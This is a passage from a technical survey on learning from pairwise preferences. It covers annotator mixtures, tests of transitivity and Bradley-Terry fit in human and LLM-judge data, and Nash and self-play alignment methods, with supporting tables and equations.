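where $w_k$ is the share of type $k$. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) used this idea to group users by their choices. Newer versions of DPO, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes, alternate between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. With enough types, a mixture can approximate any population of consistent rankers.

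A latent variable $z$ can describe each annotator's tastes on a continuous scale, rather than assigning annotators to distinct types, and the reward $r(x,y,z)$ then depends on $z$. Hierarchical models share information between annotators or questions, which helps when each has few labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with annotator-specific parameters for clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare questions, partly to avoid overfitting to individual questions.

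Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, works without records of who made each judgment. Like the rating distributions described earlier, it gives each response its own distribution of utilities, either normal or over evenly spaced values. The normal version can't produce a cycle. The version with evenly spaced values can, but because it draws each utility independently, at least one of the three preference rates in a cycle of three responses must be about 62% or lower, so it can't represent Condorcet's three annotators, whose rates are all 67%. A population can reach 67% because the same person judges both responses in a comparison, so the two utilities need not be independent.

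The method is still useful for detecting disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

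| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, average utility | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalises responses that do well on one objective and badly on the other. Learning the distribution reduced jailbreaks only when the researchers used this score. When they used the average instead, the model did worse than the standard one.

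If a developer knows which groups users belong to, the policy can depend on those groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that achieves the limit $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree, and the distortion approaches 1 if they share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to choose. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information.

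### Why one comparison per annotator may not be enough

Many datasets contain only anonymous comparisons, so a developer has to infer the types of annotator from the pooled rates. Different populations can produce the same rates. If half of all annotators rank three responses A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common.

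*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses. This is too strong if there are only a few types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that single comparisons identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types if there are at least five items, except in cases that have probability zero.

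Counting parameters helps explain the number five. A model with two types has $2n-1$ free parameters for $n$ responses, including the share of people in one type. Three responses give 3 pairwise rates for 5 parameters, four give 6 for 7, and five give 10 for 9, so five is the smallest number of responses with more rates than parameters. The theorem also assumes exact rates for every pair, but language-model datasets often have only two responses per prompt. A developer would therefore have to assume that the same types show up in a similar way across prompts.

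Rankings contain more information because all their comparisons come from one person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that annotators' top-three rankings are enough to identify two Plackett-Luce types when there are at least four items. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that with only three items, even complete rankings can't always identify two types.

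Asking the same annotator twice also helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare explanations for a pair that splits 50–50:

| Explanation | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator changes their answer | Annotators choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | Never |
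| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | Always |

Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Asking each annotator the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement, and adding a "no preference" option reveals ties that forced choices hide. Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator's two answers are independent given their tastes. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, lasting disagreement will look more common than it is.

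Two different comparisons from the same annotator can also improve DPO. Shirali and colleagues use them to correct its objective approximately towards the average reward. If every type of annotator labels every pair of responses, the researchers can make the method converge to the best policy, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use those pairs and still guarantee convergence to the best policy. To use all the data, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards, which takes more computation and storage.

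## How far do real preference data depart from Bradley-Terry?

Bradley-Terry fits people's votes on chatbots well when the data cover a handful of chatbots, and less well when they cover about twenty. When language models judge responses to a single prompt, their preferences form cycles and violate strong stochastic transitivity. Nobody yet knows whether people's preferences do either, because the standard datasets can't be used to test for them.

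### Three questions that need different data

Preferences may depart from Bradley-Terry in three ways. They may form a cycle. They may have a consistent order but violate strong transitivity, in which case no scalar reward with an increasing link function can represent them. Or they may satisfy strong transitivity and violate only the exact Bradley-Terry formula. To test for any of these, researchers need many judgments of each of the three pairs in some set of three responses.

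The last column of the table gives the approximate number of independent judgments per pair needed for an 80% chance of detecting the departure with a simple test at the 5% level.

| Departure | A over B | B over C | A over C | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 60 |
| Strong transitivity violated, no cycle | 70% | 70% | 65% | 820 |
| Only Bradley-Terry violated | 70% | 70% | 75% | 330 |

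These numbers depend heavily on the size of the departure. A weaker cycle, with three rates of 55%, would take about 960 judgments per pair.

With only one judgment per pair, an apparent cycle means very little. Picking each winner by coin flip produces one a quarter of the time. The responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which follow Bradley-Terry exactly, still produce one 13% of the time. Half of those cycles run A over B, B over C, C over A, and half run the other way. In general, the first direction is $e^{c}$ times as likely as the other, where $c$ is the cycle sum. Bradley-Terry sets $c$ to zero, so the two directions are equally common.

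The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who prefers higher-numbered shapes to lower-numbered ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, even though either exception reverses only one pair.

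### What the standard datasets contain

Most feedback datasets can't settle any of the three questions because of how they were built. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the responses to each prompt, so the pairs from one contractor can't form a cycle. UltraFeedback rates each response separately, so pairs ordered by overall rating can't form one either. Zhang and colleagues obtained cycles from UltraFeedback only by switching the criterion from pair to pair.

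*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million comparisons of long answers from three public sources. One of these, SHP-2, uses comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. It treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher vote score. Because these preferences follow the order of the scores, they can't form a cycle, even if readers' own preferences do.

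Chatbot Arena also provides 33,000 conversations, each with one person's vote on one pair of responses, and about 3,300 expert judgments from MT-Bench, in which six language models answered 80 questions. The MT-Bench judgments come closest to what a test needs, because they compare several responses to the same question. But six responses form 15 pairs per question, or 1,200 in total, so each pair has fewer than three votes on average.

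Huang and colleagues say that human feedback often contains cyclic patterns, citing Tversky's 1969 study of gambles and a paper by Munos and colleagues that proposes a training method. Neither cited work measured how often cycles occur in people's judgments of chatbot answers.

Bower and Balzano's data on legislative districts are closer to a real test, although they don't involve language models. The data contained violations of strong transitivity but no cycles. Each pair had enough judgments for a strong cycle to show up, but a five-point violation of strong transitivity in any one triple could easily be chance.

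### Votes on whole chatbots

Researchers can get many more votes per pair by treating chatbots as the items and pooling votes across prompts. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test for such data and applies it to human votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

They fit the scores to half of the votes and use the other half to measure how far the win rates are from the model's predictions. Squaring the gap between observed and predicted rates would count sampling noise as misfit, so they use

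$$T = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( \frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2F\,\frac{Z}{k} + F^2 \right),$$

where $Z$ is the number of wins in $k$ comparisons and $F$ is the predicted rate. The first term equals the square of the true win rate on average, so each pair contributes its true squared gap on average. To decide how large $T$ must be to reject the model, they simulate votes that follow the model exactly and take the 95th percentile of the results.

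Makur and Singh started with the five chatbots that appeared most often and added two at a time, up to 21. They repeated the test with many random splits of the votes. With few chatbots, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, not far above the 5% expected from a perfect fit. Groups of about nine chatbots still fitted well, but with 21 chatbots, about 60% of the splits exceeded the threshold. The logistic and normal links gave similar results.

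Several things could explain the misfit besides cycles or a wrong link. The researchers counted votes separately for each order in which a pair of responses appeared. Both models predict the same rate for the two orders, so any order bias counts as misfit. Pooling votes across prompts can also produce misfit, even if Bradley-Terry holds for every prompt. And a test with more chatbots can detect smaller departures if the number of votes per pair stays the same. The result is evidence against one fixed score per chatbot, but it doesn't show that a reward model that reads the prompt would fail the same way.

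### Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky designed his 1969 experiments to produce cycles in individual people's preferences. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober later gave his gambles to language models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026). The table shows one of his sets of gambles, with the average winnings added.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
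|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky proposed that his participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the gamble with the better chance when they were far apart. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who follows it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but E to A.

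In Tversky's main experiment, five gambles formed ten pairs, and each participant chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it most of the time, so he treated violations of weak stochastic transitivity as intransitive preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because a person's preferences can change from one choice to the next. They describe two academic advisers who repeatedly choose where to meet a student, with these results:

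| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Changing but consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Possible |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Satisfied | Impossible |

Jim's adviser always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but the three days together produce a cycle, as Condorcet's three annotators do. The rates at which Bob's adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 210%. Any mixture of consistent rankings gives at most 200%, so no such mixture can explain these choices.

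Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. They concluded that preferences appear generally transitive, even in experiments designed to make them intransitive.

The limit is fairly loose, however. A person with a real cyclic preference who answered at random two thirds of the time would follow the cycle in 67% of choices on each pair, which satisfies the limit. With 20 choices per pair, a test of one triple would detect a violation only if the three rates averaged about 77% or more. The data are therefore compatible with consistent rankings that change, but they don't rule out noisy cycles.

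Regenwetter and colleagues' method assumes that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this with analysing which choices a person makes together. If a preference lasts for a whole session, the overall choice rates can hide cycles. For example, someone who has one cycle among three options in half of the sessions and the opposite cycle in the rest would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time. Researchers would need to look at the combinations of choices to detect the cycles.

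Results differ on how often Tversky's pattern occurs. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and fit a simplified version of Tversky's additive-difference model. The model fits most people's choices very well, and many people violate weak transitivity in the predicted way. But *Risky decision making* (2016) describes newer studies that did not reproduce the pattern and found few people whose choices matched it.

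Part of the dispute is about what counts as intransitive, since Regenwetter and colleagues do not accept a violation of weak transitivity as evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) make a similar objection to a brain study that classified participants with a numerical index of intransitivity, arguing that the index has no basis in a quantitative model of choice.

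No scalar reward can produce the rates of Jim's adviser, whether her preferences are cyclic or just change from day to day. But the remedy depends on the cause. Adding the building she is in to the model's input would solve the problem only if her preferences are consistent within each day.

In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items. A similar experiment could test preferences among chatbot answers, but comparing five responses to one prompt would take 150 judgments per person, and people might remember their earlier answers.

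### Language models as judges

Researchers can have language models judge the same pairs as often as they like, so the evidence on the models' judgments is much better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. The table shows how often the verdicts on three models' answers to the same instruction were intransitive.

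| Models whose answers the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First much better, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two similar, third much worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate is close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Its order bias affected at least one comparison for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were more common when its verdicts depended on the order of the answers, but some remained when every verdict was the same in both orders. Order bias therefore can't explain all of them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced order bias but increased the number of cycles.

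Both judges are older models, and researchers have found cycles in other models of similar age. For example, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Llama 3 8B gave intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of cases on responses from two public datasets.

Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models with one another, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycles when they averaged its verdicts over all instructions. There were smaller departures from Bradley-Terry, however. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Under any scalar reward with an increasing link, two models that tie must have the same win rate against a third. Taken at face value, these rates therefore violate strong transitivity as well as Bradley-Terry. The violation is slight, though, and if the tie was a narrow lead for GPT-4-Turbo that rounds to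 50%, the rates violate only Bradley-Terry's exact formula.

Even so, the choice of baseline affected the leaderboard. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 possible baselines. On average, 61% kept their rank when one baseline was swapped for another. Some of these changes may come from models that are nearly tied.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry to the results. After they corrected for answer length, this method raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley-Terry can therefore be useful for ranking even when a judge's verdicts do not follow it, as long as the comparisons include a wide range of opponents.

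*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) removes cycles from the preference data. This improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, which the paper takes as a sign that most of the cycles were noise. But these tasks need some order among the responses, so removing cycles could help even if the preferences behind them were real.

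Song and colleagues avoided sampling noise by reading choice probabilities directly from 20 openly available language models. They used five sets of gambles, including three of Tversky's, each written in six formats, for a total of 30 conditions. Of the 6,000 triples, 330 were intransitive, and 222 of these followed the pattern Tversky had predicted for people. Showing 12 of the models their ten most recent choices reduced the average number of conditions that satisfied weak transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1.

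Song and colleagues report that language models violate transitivity far more often than people do on these gambles. The comparison is not quite fair, because even a tiny violation in a model's exact probabilities counts, while human studies such as Regenwetter and colleagues' allow for sampling error.

### A test of strong transitivity

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven openly available language models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

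Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. Each model judged every pair under four versions of the prompt and in both orders, several times each, with random letters as labels. Chawla and colleagues then ranked the items by average win rate and calculated the average shortfall from strong transitivity:

$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC}) - p_{AC}\big),$$

where A, B and C are three items in ranked order and $p_{AB}$ is the observed rate at which the model chose A over B.

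Sampling noise alone makes $D$ positive. To see how much it contributes, the researchers fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each pair's rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. In nearly every case, the real $D$ was significantly larger than the simulated values. GPT-OSS 20B's choices, for example, formed a cycle. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

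They repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order to check that differences between prompts or orders weren't responsible. For every model and task except Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives, which they don't report, all eight combinations had a larger shortfall than the simulations predicted. The paper gives the significance level as 0.01 in one place and 0.05 in another. The typical excess ranged from 1.1 to 9.2 percentage points, except for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, where it was only 0.02 points.

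The simulation is approximate because equal reward gaps give smaller differences in average win rate near the top and bottom of a ranking. Even perfect Bradley-Terry data would therefore not fit the curve exactly. This could matter for an excess of 0.02 points, but it is unlikely to explain an excess of several points.

The paper states that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, so no single ranking, however noisy, could explain the results. As the previous section explained, this is true only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The test therefore rules out a single scalar reward with one link function, but not correlated noise or noise that varies more for some items than for others.

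### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model switches between several consistent rankings. They fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, like the mixtures of annotators in the previous section. Each ranking $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ and its own rate of random guessing. The mixture is a random utility model because it generates each judgment by drawing a ranking and then adding noise.

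The effective number of rankings, $\exp\big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\big)$, where $\pi_k$ is the weight on ranking $k$, describes how many rankings matter. It equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks the four fits that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
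| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

Of the 24 language-model fits that converged, 15 had more than one substantial ranking. Estimates of close to five rankings are less certain, because the method recovered rankings less accurately in tests on artificial data with five.

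The other nine fits are a problem for this explanation. A single Bradley-Terry ranking with random guessing satisfies strong transitivity, but the earlier test found violations in the same data. For example, OLMo 3 on half-lives has an effective number of 1.00 and an excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain such cases. It may be correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish from a mixture.

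The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry for most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, because a model can also be inconsistent about a fact. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking.

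The human results come from votes in the original Moral Machine experiment. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives instead, and the remaining 15% has no clear interpretation. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings resembles either of the two largest human components.

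Many people voted on each pair, so the human components may reflect disagreement between people rather than changes in any one person's preferences. Chawla and colleagues also don't report results from their prompt and order checks of strong transitivity for people.

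## What can be optimised when there is no single reward?

When preferences form a cycle, each response in it loses to another, so there may be no best response. A developer can train the policy to beat a fixed opponent, which turns the preferences back into one score per response. Or the developer can look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy may have to choose between several responses at random.

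This section uses an example in which preferences form a cycle but differ in strength. Judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

### Beating a fixed opponent

In 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an objective stated directly in terms of preferences. The developer picks a fixed policy $\mu$ as the opponent and maximises

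$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

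The solution has the same form as in RLHF, but a score replaces the reward. The score is the average of $\Psi$, applied to the probability that the response is preferred, over opposing responses drawn from $\mu$. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the response's win rate against $\mu$, and the method is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the score is the ordinary reward minus a constant, so the objective matches that of RLHF and DPO.

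Either way, each response ends up with a single number. Which response gets the highest number depends on the opponent:

| Opponent's mix of A, B and C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 53% | 57% | 40% | B |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 60% | 54% | 28% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 51% | 38% | 54% | C |

IPO doesn't need a separate preference model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its loss for a recorded choice of $y_c$ over $y_r$:

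$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac12 \right)^2.$$

Each record pulls the gap between the two terms towards one half. If 70% of judges choose A over B, 70% of the records pull A's lead towards +0.5 and the rest pull it towards −0.5, so the average target is 0.2. The targets around the example's cycle are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and no three scores can meet them all. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives A 0.03, B 0.07 and C −0.10, the same spacing as the win rates in the table's first row. IPO still produces a ranking by one score, although the survey describes it as free of any preference model because it does not assume Bradley-Terry.

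IPO helps most in practice when judges are nearly unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can override the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The IPO loss is smallest at a gap of one half, which with $\beta = 0.1$ means the odds of writing A rather than B are about 148 times those under the reference policy. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only this ratio, so the probabilities of both responses can still drift far from the reference.

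### A policy that no other policy beats

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes the von Neumann winner as a goal. This is a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time against every option, so the goal doesn't depend on a chosen opponent.

To find it in the example, let the policy write A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against an opponent that always writes A, the policy's chance of winning is 10 percentage points above even when it writes C and 20 points below when it writes B, so it breaks even overall when $c = 2b$. Against B, it gains 20 points when it writes A and loses 40 when it writes C, so $a = 2c$. The policy therefore writes A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. It also ties with an opponent that always writes C, and therefore with any mixture of the three. B gets the smallest share, even though it had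 the highest score against the uniform opponent.

For a finite set of responses, there is always a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If an opponent had to announce its policy first, we could copy it and win half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of announcement makes no difference when both sides can randomise, so we can guarantee at least half even if we announce first. When both sides use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

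If one response beats every other more than half the time, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that response. Randomness is needed only when no such response exists.

Dudík and colleagues also show that copying an option doesn't change how much probability the von Neumann winner gives each distinct option. Suppose we add an exact copy of B to the example. A's average win rate against the other responses rises from 55% to 60%, while B's falls from 60% to 57%, so A now ranks first by average win rate. The von Neumann winner just divides B's 14% between the two copies. This is useful for language models, which often write several versions of the same answer.

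According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this goal for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models as Nash learning from human feedback, with the objective

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

They illustrate its appeal with three groups of people who each care about only one pair of responses. The first group prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward is highest for A, so a policy that maximises it always produces A. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the equilibrium policy barely changes, but the reward-maximising policy switches to always producing B.

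Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences. But the contrast is weaker under ordinary RLHF, because the three rewards are nearly equal here and the usual penalty would keep the policy close to the reference instead of letting it jump from one response to another.

### Win rates and log-odds give different policies

The equilibrium depends on the scale used for the payoffs. Munos and colleagues use win rates, while Zhang and colleagues use GPM's preference scores, which are log-odds. In the example, the log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C, and 0.41 for C over A. Each response's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the payoff between the other two, which gives:

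| Payoff | B beats C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 90% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Log-odds | 90% | 64% | 12% | 25% |
| Win rate | 99.9% | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Log-odds | 99.9% | 85% | 5% | 10% |

The log-odds policy in the second row is not a von Neumann winner in Dudík and colleagues' sense, because C beats it 51.7% of the time. In the last two rows, one preference becomes almost unanimous. Log-odds have no upper limit, while a win rate can't exceed 100%, so that one pair has a much larger effect on the log-odds policy. GPM's scores are bounded, which limits the effect.

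Win rates and log-odds give the same equilibrium when one response beats all the others, since the log-odds are positive exactly when the win rate is above half. The choice between them matters only when the equilibrium mixes responses, and the preferences alone don't determine which to use. A developer who wants the policy to win as often as possible should use win rates. Log-odds also take into account how decisive each win is.

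### Learning by self-play

A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to solve the game directly. Self-play methods approach the equilibrium step by step. In each round, the policy competes against its current self, and training makes the responses that did well more likely:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the policy starts with equal shares of A, B and C, and $\eta = 5$. The first update raises B to 44%, because B wins so often against C. With B more common, A has the highest win rate, and after four updates its share is 81%. C beats A, so C's share then begins to grow.

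The policy keeps circling, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium grows with every update. But the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, and the standard guarantee covers only this average. After $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, the best possible opponent's advantage over the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

**Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO)**, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns this update into a regression. For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses, and the preference model estimates each one's average win rate $\hat P$ against the whole batch. Training then minimises

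$$\Big( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big) \Big)^2,$$

so a response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely.

**General Preference Optimization (GPO)**, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the win rate with the average preference score. If the scores are bounded, its average policy has the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee, but that policy approaches the log-odds equilibrium.

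**Nash-MD**, from Munos and colleagues, addresses the circling. The policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

and the next policy starts from that blend. Both players also pay a penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the reference policy, which guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges, with a Kullback-Leibler distance from the equilibrium of at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. A developer therefore doesn't have to store and combine many old copies of a language model. But with $\tau = 0.1$, this bound needs about 8,000 exact updates to fall to 0.1, and a neural network makes only approximate ones.

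Munos and colleagues tested several versions of Nash learning on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy, which used a blend close to the current policy, beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and a pure self-play policy 59.2% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. It also beat the starting model less often than the RLHF policy did (94.3% against 99.0%), so training against the wrong opponent can't be the only reason it did badly. They did not tune each method separately, and they say the test was not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF.

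**Dynamic SPPO (DSPPO)**, from Huang and colleagues, changes the preference model as training proceeds. If $s_T$ is HRC's reward difference and $s_C$ is its embedding term, the score in round $t$ is

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big) s_T + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big) s_C.$$

The idea is to teach general quality first and finer distinctions later. The average policy keeps the $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee because $s_t$ approaches the full HRC score quickly enough.

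In practice, Huang and colleagues trained for only three rounds, with $\lambda = 1$. The embedding term had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward difference always had more than its normal weight. The policy therefore never trained on the full HRC score. The guarantee also has little bearing on the result after so few rounds, and the researchers evaluated the latest policy rather than the average.

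### GPM's policies won more often but wrote longer answers

Zhang and colleagues used Bradley-Terry and GPM preference models to train Llama 3 8B policies with SPPO and GPO. They measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the policies' answers to a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4-Turbo's tendency to favour long answers. The table compares the policies after three rounds, with the size of the preference model in the first column.

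| Preference model and method | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 65% |

Across the three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same policies, GPM again had the higher raw win rate in all 12, and the higher length-controlled win rate in four.

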